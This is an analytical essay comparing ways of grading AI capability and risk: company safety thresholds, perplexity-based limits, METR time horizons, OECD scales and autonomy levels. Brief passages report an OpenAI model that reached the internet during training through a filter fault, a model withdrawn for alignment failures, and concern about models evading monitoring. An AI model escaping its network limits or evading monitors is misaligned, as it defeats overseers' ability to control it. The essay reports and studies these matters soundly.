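Since May 2024, Google DeepMind has used "critical capability levels" to mark the point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 17, 2026, replaced a version from September 2025 and added a second kind of threshold, "tracked capability levels", in some areas. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this change and a stricter security standard, but criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability.

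The same criticism applies to much of the industry. Eight of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include conditions for halting development, and the company itself generally decides whether those conditions have been met.

### One model, several grades

Each area has its own thresholds, so a model gets a separate grade in each. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High in biology and chemistry but not in cybersecurity or self-improvement. The biology grade required safeguards against people seeking help with weapons, but not restrictions on ordinary programming.

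In the fall of 2026, Anthropic applied two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower concerns help with known kinds of weapons, and the higher concerns help with novel ones. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one.

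The November judgment is harder to support because it requires evidence that a model can't do something. A model may fail a test only because the testers didn't bring out its full ability. Testers also can't write an answer key for a weapon nobody has invented. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes a more general problem. Companies justify releases partly by showing an upper limit on the risk, but a test no longer shows a limit once models pass it. The essay suggests testing models on unsolved problems.

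Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed with Anthropic's judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. Results in mathematics partly support this doubt. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when an upgrade suddenly started producing groundbreaking results. Testing the previous model would have given little warning. A jump in weapons research might be slower, since ideas there still need laboratory work.

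A developer can also offer a model that has crossed a threshold with different safeguards for different customers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that Anthropic sells one model under two names. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A vaccine laboratory, for example, might need more detail about a virus than Anthropic would want to give everyone. Both products have the same capability, so they are on the same side of every threshold. The difference in risk depends on the safeguards and on who is using the model.

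### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before, based on those results and expert assessments.

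Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI said it had become more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training because of this evidence, rapid progress in its own research, and a separate incident involving Hugging Face. This fits the rule that Critical capabilities require safeguards during development. As with Opus 4, the company acted without waiting for proof that the model met the threshold.

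OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Even with a confirmed Critical grade, the framework would have allowed OpenAI to release the model if it sufficiently reduced the risks. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends the safeguards needed to do that.

OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model is able to do, but in two later setbacks the company reacted to how a model had behaved. On September 20 an internal model connected to the internet during training through a fault in the network filters. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models and resumed training 11 days later, Infobae reports. The company also withdrew a planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #188*.

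### One click of approval

Feng, McDonald and Zhang object to thresholds that count only what an agent can do alone. In their example, a risky agent would fall below such a threshold because it needs a single click of approval.

OpenAI's April 2025 definition of Critical for cybersecurity could miss a dangerous model that needs a little human help. One way for a model to qualify is to find and develop working attacks on many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". Suppose testers give an agent 50 such systems, and it breaks into three by itself but 41 when someone approves the last step. The agent looks fairly safe by the first figure, but a criminal would readily approve all 50 attacks. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for fully automating entry-level research has a similar gap, since an agent that needed human approval once a day would not fully automate the work.

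The click helps protect against an AI system attacking on its own initiative, because the person can refuse, but it offers almost no protection when the person is the attacker. Thresholds for biological weapons largely avoid this problem because they are usually based on how much a model helps someone. For cyberattacks, testers could use Feng's assisted evaluation and report both figures, the three and the 41.

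### A shared limit measured by perplexity

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the common yardstick. Pachocki had argued for it the week before.

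A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose it gave the four tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is each probability:

(0.693 + 1.386 + 0.693 + 1.386) / 4 ≈ 1.04

Perplexity is *e*<sup>1.04</sup>, or about 2.83. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the four tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

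Pachocki reports log-perplexity on OpenAI's internal code. The perplexities in this table follow from his figures, assuming natural logarithms:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking mathematics |
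| Next window | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity score, which is Pachocki's main argument for using perplexity as the measure. The companies' existing thresholds work only for dangers that someone has already named and tested for. A limit on perplexity would also apply to abilities nobody has foreseen, which partly answers Mowshowitz's worry about step changes. Pachocki wants developers to stop at a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the method of reading a model's written reasoning.

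*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Perplexity also doesn't compare models with people, so a score of 0.76 doesn't show how far a model exceeds human ability, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. An agreement could also face legal trouble. In September four paying subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to a slowdown that would hold back their products.

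Pachocki concedes that the measure has weaknesses. Companies test on different data. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, so small improvements near it could bring large gains in ability. The measure also doesn't capture progress made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, focused his December 4 reply on that last weakness. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's scores and called the measure an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the measure doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results.

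Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on log-perplexity, which he calls pretraining loss, and on an internal Anthropic index of overall capability. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

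A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the most capable of the four. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz noticed the same thing in OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite being released almost three years apart. He still considers perplexity useful, as long as it isn't the only measure.

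Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. They could then stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing.

His third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models pursue the wrong goals. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

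Some laws instead set thresholds based on the computing power used in training, but these also miss some models. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer.

Kaplan would track loss, capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also supports having outside auditors work inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Amodei has suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days for the delay. Unlike a threshold, a fixed delay would apply even when the tests had underestimated the model. The auditors could use that time to look for abilities the tests had missed.

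## Ability profiles and task length instead of levels

Pachocki would compare models by one number, while Kaplan would track four things. Researchers who want to replace the single scale of levels are divided in much the same way. Some score each ability separately and publish the whole profile, as the four-function model of 2000 did for automation. Others want one continuous measure in familiar units, such as hours of work.

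### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a body of mostly wealthy countries that compares their economies, schools and policies. In June 2025 it released its AI Capability Indicators, which cover nine human abilities, each on its own five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, such as keyword search, and level 5 covers everything people can do with that ability.

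Thirty-two experts wrote the technical chapters behind the scales, and another 25 reviewed them, according to an OECD summary. Ideally, people and AI systems would take the same tests, but for many abilities no such tests exist. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that the experts filled the gaps with competitions, analyses of individual systems and their own judgment. For vision, which had some of the best evidence, the experts graded 120 applications from a database of more than 600, then rated 32 component skills using published research, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's own answers. For social interaction, they mostly analyzed a few well-known systems.

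Each rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. It describes the best of the whole field, so no single system needs to have this profile:

| Ability | Rating | Main weaknesses the experts found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Reasoning, learning after training, subtle meaning |
| Social interaction | 2 | Reading social cues, adapting to unwritten rules |
| Problem solving | 2 | Common sense, open-ended situations |
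| Creativity | 3 | Intentions, judging its own work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2–3 | Knowing how confident to be on unfamiliar subjects |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Learning quickly and while in use |
| Vision | 3 | Changing real-world conditions |
| Manipulation | 2 | Fragile or irregular objects, clutter |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Unpredictable settings, dealing with people |

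The experts set these ratings in November 2024, so they are two years old. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, and its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* made updating a priority for the year. In June 2026 the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, showed new publications but no revised ratings.

Some of the level descriptions also need work. The example for level 5, the top level, of metacognition is an assistant that must find a file whose name refers to an eclipse, decide how close a match is good enough, and email the file to someone called Jason. Companies now sell personal agents for errands like this, so either AI has reached level 5 on some metacognitive tasks or the example is too easy for its level.

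The problem-solving scale has a less obvious flaw. It mostly grades how untidy a problem is, so AI could transform mathematics without moving up the scale. Level 2 includes mathematics problems stated in the subject's usual terms, level 3 covers problems in everyday language, and the higher levels involve spotting and solving problems in messy social situations. By that description, the unit distance conjecture is a level 2 problem even though it stayed open for 80 years, while noticing that a pupil is being bullied belongs at level 5.

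Even with separate scales, some properties still have to be weighed against each other. The social scale combines seven dimensions, including memory, identity and having a body. GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both get level 2 on it. GPT-4o remembers conversations well and solves more social problems than AIBO, but it has no body. AIBO has a body and basic social perception. Anyone choosing between them would need the seven separate results.

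A profile can be reduced to one number for a particular purpose. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares the nine ratings with what each occupation requires and calculates an "AI Capability Gap". The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that need judgment in context, an understanding of other people and responsibility for decisions. This number is easier to defend than an overall average because a job's requirements justify giving some abilities more weight than others. But it is only as current as the ratings, so an occupation could look safe in 2026 because of something AI couldn't do in 2024.

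### Ten abilities added together

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

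| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders may disagree.

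The zeros for long-term memory storage mean that neither model could keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can hide a gap like this. Suppose system A scores 10 on nine abilities and 0 on storing memories, while system B scores 9 on everything:

- **A:** (9 × 10) + 0 = 90%
- **B:** 10 × 9 = 90%

Systems A and B have the same score, but B could learn a new colleague's name and use it next week, while A would have to be told every morning. Grading each system by its lowest ability would separate them, with 0 for A and 9 for B, but it would also give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a 0 and miss all the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

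Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. Someone who gave speed no weight and mathematics double weight would score GPT-5 at 64% but GPT-4 at only 28%. The weights can change both how far AI seems to have come and how fast it seems to be improving.

Products often work around a model's weaknesses. A coding agent can keep a whole project in its working memory, and a chatbot can look up facts it would otherwise get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. The warning is fair for jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience. For shorter jobs, a user may not care whether the model remembers a fact or finds it in a file, so a score for the model alone can underestimate the product. Google DeepMind's own ten-ability proposal would avoid this underestimate by testing the whole system.

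### How METR measures a time horizon

METR replaces the list of abilities with a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five steps:

1. Collect tasks. METR uses more than a hundred, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check.
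2. Time skilled people. The professionals METR hires have about five years' experience on average and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take two, four and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long, because 2 × 4 × 8 = 64 and the cube root of 64 is 4.
3. Run the AI system. The model gets software tools and makes six attempts at each task. Reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
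4. Fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer.
5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.86. A model with a four-hour horizon would then have these chances:

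| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

If the curve still held at 99% reliability, a company that needed that level could trust this model only with tasks of about a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

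The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is also an average over tasks, and the model may be much more reliable on some than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which kinds of task the model does well can expect it to succeed on those more than half the time.

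The human times have biases in both directions. METR thinks they probably overstate how long the tasks would take someone who already knows the project, because its contractors start with no background. But the calculation leaves out people who failed, which can make a hard task look shorter than it is.

### The November 2026 figures

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

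METR needed harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a plausible range of five to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

The choice of tasks affects the growth rate as well. METR (2026) revised its task set in January, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models hadn't changed, but progress since 2024 now looked much faster:

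| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, for 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Original tasks, since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Revised tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. A 3.6-month doubling time is still about tenfold growth a year, so the November estimate shows little sign of a return to the 2019–2025 pace.

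Horizons, unlike levels, can be compared as ratios, but a model with twice the horizon of another isn't necessarily twice as capable. A 20-hour task may require one more good idea than a 10-hour task, or it may only require more typing.

### Clean tasks and real work

METR acknowledges that its tasks, unlike most jobs, rarely depend on earlier conversations or knowledge of a company, and have answers a computer can check. It expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the original tasks involved no other agents, and that few required careful use of a limited resource or penalized mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR used times from a small, unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers.

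The criticism is right about job losses but too harsh on the measure as a whole. Models from different years attempt the same tasks, and their improvement is real even if the tasks are artificial.

METR's November update includes tasks that are harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

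OpenAI's records of its own research provide a better comparison with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents still failed slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, although METR's horizon for the best public models is 27 hours. The kind of work mattered a lot. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

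Fitting METR's kind of curve to each pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon thus grew by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, compared with nearly 4 at METR's rate. Each curve rests on only two points, and both horizons require extrapolating beyond the data, especially the March one. Still, the result fits Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks and that the gap is growing.

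Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat "27 hours" as a forecast of what an agent will do in an office. But success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled between March and October, so the evidence doesn't show that progress on real work is slow.

### The case for one number

A profile of nine or ten abilities makes it hard to tell whether AI is improving faster than it was last year. A single number would make this easier, and it would lose little information if models that do better on one test usually do better on the others. Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people's test scores, and they use the term "general factor" for what the scores have in common.

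How much one factor can summarize depends on how closely the scores rise together. Suppose researchers give many models ten tests, and every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. After putting the tests on a common scale, the best single factor accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + 9*r*) / 10

A single number captures 73% of the differences among models when the correlation between abilities is 0.7, but only 37% when it is 0.3. At the lower correlation, a profile is clearly worth the extra work.

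Ho and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their statistical model gives every AI model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predicts a score from the difference between them:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Here *a* sets how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model with a capability of 2 should score 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 2 and 12% at difficulty 4. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, provided other models' results link the tests. This is useful because companies stop running old benchmarks once models score nearly full marks. METR's curve has the same shape, but METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, while Ho and colleagues infer it from the scores.

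There is evidence that abilities rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that various AI capabilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in pretraining. In the table by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities, the same on three and lower on none. *METR Time Horizons* also notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising faster at about the same time as METR's time horizon.

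Researchers can also use a composite index to answer questions that a profile can't. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and used the company's index to measure its progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

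Part of the correlation comes from comparing models of different ages. Among children aged four to fourteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. Similarly, a 2026 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything. Two models released in the same month may score nearly the same on the general factor, and the differences it leaves out could decide which is better for a buyer's task.

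A single factor also can't reveal a weakness that every model shares. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing long-term memories, so that ability contributed nothing to the difference between them. If every other model also scored zero, a factor could explain all the variation between models and still miss the most serious gap in the table. It would also miss any ability that nobody tests. Perplexity has a narrower version of this problem because it covers only pretraining.

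Aguilera Briones makes a more basic objection. He considers Google DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability score and François Chollet's tests of how efficiently a system learns new skills to be "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one. Their definitions do differ, but the quantities could still rise together, as height and weight do, and only data can show whether they do. Even a high correlation would only justify using one to predict the others, and wouldn't settle which of them should be called general intelligence.

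### What the measures leave out about autonomy

An AI system could score 100% on the ten abilities and still do nothing until someone asks it a question. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Self-Sustaining AI", for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Lassiter and Bent likewise treat autonomy as one of five dimensions of being an agent, alongside interaction with the environment, learning, pursuit of goals and consistency over time.

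The OECD scales are less consistent about whether a system must start its own work. At level 5, the top of the creativity scale, a system decides for itself what to produce and when, so a program that wrote prize-winning novels on request would not reach it. The language scale doesn't depend on who starts the work.

The hours in a time horizon are how long the tasks take humans. METR explicitly rejects the common reading of "27 hours" as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon might finish a 27-hour task in an afternoon. The horizon also doesn't measure autonomy, since the agent's user might have it ask permission before every command.

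Companies can therefore have very capable models and still keep people closely involved. Anthropic's staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions. Claude Code's working times come closer to measuring autonomy in use. Even the longest runs in January 2026 were mostly far shorter than the 12-hour horizon that METR first measured for Claude Opus 4.6 the following month. The two figures are compatible because a horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can do.

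## The same systems graded on every scale

METR's time horizon leaves out how closely anyone supervises an agent, and the autonomy levels leave out how good its work is. The differences between the schemes are easiest to see when they all grade the same six systems:

- a calculator program on a phone
- AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins
- a Waymo taxi with nobody at the wheel
- Claude Opus 5.5 as a chat model, without tools
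- the same model in Claude Code, asking before most actions
- the same coding agent in auto mode, while its user is asleep

The last three run on one model, so any difference between them comes from their tools or their permissions.

### Six systems and four properties

Each property needs its own grades, and a 3 in one column doesn't equal a 3 in another.

| Grade | Performance | Generality | Autonomy | Agency |
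|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worse than most people with the skill | One task | Responds once per request | Returns an answer |
| 2 | Near the middle of people with the skill | Related tasks in one field | Takes many steps, with approval for most | Has a fixed set of actions |
| 3 | Better than most people with the skill | Tasks in many fields | Works for hours but may stop to ask | Can write and run new programs |
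| 4 | Better than everyone | Nearly every cognitive task | Does the whole job without its user | Can do nearly anything a person could |

Performance refers to how well each system does its main job, which for the last three is writing software. A question mark means a reasonable person could choose a different grade.

| System | Performance | Generality | Autonomy | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
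| Calculator | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaFold | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Driverless taxi | 3? | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Chat model | 2? | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding agent, asking | 3? | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Coding agent, unattended | 3? | 3 | 3? | 3 |

By Waymo's own count, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver. But that average includes drunk and reckless drivers, so beating it doesn't show what share of drivers the cars outperform. The chat model gets a lower grade than the coding agents because it can't run its code to find mistakes.

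The unattended agent gets 3 for autonomy because it may still have to wait for its user. According to Anthropic, if auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. The taxi gets 4 because its passenger only chooses the destination. The taxi may request help from Waymo's remote staff, but they aren't its users.

The taxi scores only 2 for agency because it can do little besides steer, brake and signal, although any of these can kill someone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count consequences in their efficacy scale, on which they rate a Waymo car above a Claude model with tools.

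None of the four columns measures reliability, so a much worse model in auto mode would still get a 3 for autonomy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, distinguishes how much autonomy people give a system from how reliably the system uses it.

### The level each scheme gives

A dash means that the scheme gives no level.

| Scheme | Calculator | AlphaFold | Taxi | Chat model | Agent, asking | Agent, unattended | Reason for dashes |
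|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of automation, 2000 list (1–10) | 1? | 1? | 9? | 4? | 5 | 7? | |
| Driving levels (0–5) | – | – | 4 | – | – | – | Covers only driving |
| Google DeepMind's grid (0–5) | 0, narrow | 5, narrow | 2 or more, narrow? | 1, general? | 1, general? | 1, general? | |
| Google DeepMind's autonomy table (0–5) | 0 | 4 | 4? | 2 | 3? | 5? | |
| OpenAI's stages (1–5) | – | 4? | 3? | 2? | 3 | 3 | A calculator fits no stage |
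| User roles for agents (1–5) | – | – | 5? | – | 2? | 4 | Covers only systems that take actions |
| Research autonomy (0–5) | 0 | 1? | – | 1? | 2? | 3? | Covers only research |
| Anthropic's lower weapons threshold | – | – | – | Reached | Reached | Reached | Covers only Anthropic's models |
| METR's time horizon | – | – | – | – | Hours | Hours | Needs an agent with software tools |

The OECD's scales grade the best of the whole field, so they give no single system a level.

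Morris and colleagues expect a car that can drive itself anywhere to be at level 4 or 5 of the narrow column. They don't place a car that works only in certain cities, and the available crash figures support little more than a rating of "at least Competent" for such a car.

The coding agent that asks for approval fits level 2 of the user roles better than level 4, since the programmer can edit the code or take over at any time. At level 4 the user is an approver, who deals only with obstacles and important decisions, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives low autonomy to any agent that must consult its user before each action.

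AlphaFold gets a 4 on OpenAI's stages only because it fits the short label for stage 4, "AI that can aid in invention". It can't hold a conversation, so it fails stage 1. The taxi likewise gets a 3 only because it takes actions, which fits the short label for stage 3.

### Where the order reverses

Google DeepMind's grid ranks performance, and AlphaFold scores 5 on it because it is better than any scientist at its one task. The unattended coding agent scores 1. On the research scale, which ranks autonomy, the agent scores 3 and AlphaFold only 1, because AlphaFold does nothing until a biologist gives it a protein. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also classes AlphaFold's predictions as static, because AlphaFold doesn't revise them when new results come in.

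AlphaFold ranks above the chat model in Google DeepMind's autonomy table but below it on the 2000 list, although both scales are meant to describe how people and machines divide the work. The likely reason is that AlphaFold performs well, and the autonomy table seems to place better-performing systems higher.

The calculator and AlphaFold have the same grades for all four properties, but the grid puts them at opposite ends because a calculator isn't AI. None of the four properties measures whether a system is AI. Predicting a protein's shape is also much harder than multiplying two numbers, but comparing the programs with people doesn't show that difference, because both already outperform everyone.

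The taxi ranks above the unattended agent on any scale that measures how little the user does, such as the 2000 list and the user roles. The agent has more generality and agency, and it can also rank higher on autonomy if autonomy is defined differently. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) grades computer systems by who may change them. It separates carrying out a decision from having the authority to revise how the system makes it, and counts only the second as autonomy. The scale has three levels: an AI can adjust a system's settings, rewrite its code, or redesign it.

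A Waymo taxi makes every steering decision, but it isn't on Tan's ladder if Waymo's engineers make all the changes to its software. A company's scheduling program would be on the second rung if a coding agent rewrote it whenever the workload changed, though strictly the grade applies to the program and not the agent.

### Changes from the model, the tools and the permissions

Giving the chat model tools raises its agency from 1 to 3. Its performance also rises, because it can now run its code, read any error messages and try again. METR can measure its time horizon only after this change.

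Turning off the coding agent's requests for approval raises only its autonomy. In the table of schemes, this moves the agent up on four scales: the 2000 list, Google DeepMind's autonomy table, the user roles and the research levels. Its ratings on the grid, OpenAI's stages, the weapons threshold and the time horizon stay the same.

By contrast, a better model could raise the agent's grade on the grid, take it past another safety threshold and lengthen its time horizon, while the user still approved the same kinds of action as before.

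Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that memory and better reasoning can also change the profile of an agent built on the same model. They ask when one agent becomes a different agent, and recommend reassessing agents regularly in each place people use them. But their example can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the tools, because it compares ChatGPT-3.5 without tools to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

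In Claude Code, the settings for autonomy and agency are mostly separate. According to Anthropic, permission modes control whether the agent asks before acting, and the sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, limits what its actions can reach. Some permission modes affect both autonomy and agency. In plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes but doesn't edit the source code, so it has less of both.

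The difference between agents that ask permission and agents that don't is also smaller in practice than the table suggests. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission requests, although they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. A programmer who approves every request without reading it gives the agent nearly as much freedom as one who leaves it unsupervised, though the agent still has to wait for each approval.

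### When one system is above another

Let *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>4</sub> be system A's grades for the four properties, and *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>4</sub> be system B's. A is above B without dispute only if

*a<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *b<sub>i</sub>* for every property *i*, and *a<sub>j</sub>* > *b<sub>j</sub>* for at least one property *j*.

Economists call this Pareto dominance. It needs no weights, and it survives any renumbering of the grades that keeps their order.

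The six systems make 15 pairs, and the rule orders only three. The unattended agent is above the asking agent, and both are above the chat model. The calculator and AlphaFold are tied. In the other 11 pairs, each system is higher than the other on at least one property, so ranking them on a ladder requires weighing one property against another.

A single judgment call can change this count. If the unattended agent were graded 4 on autonomy, it would match the taxi on performance and autonomy and beat it on generality and agency, so it would rank above the taxi without dispute.

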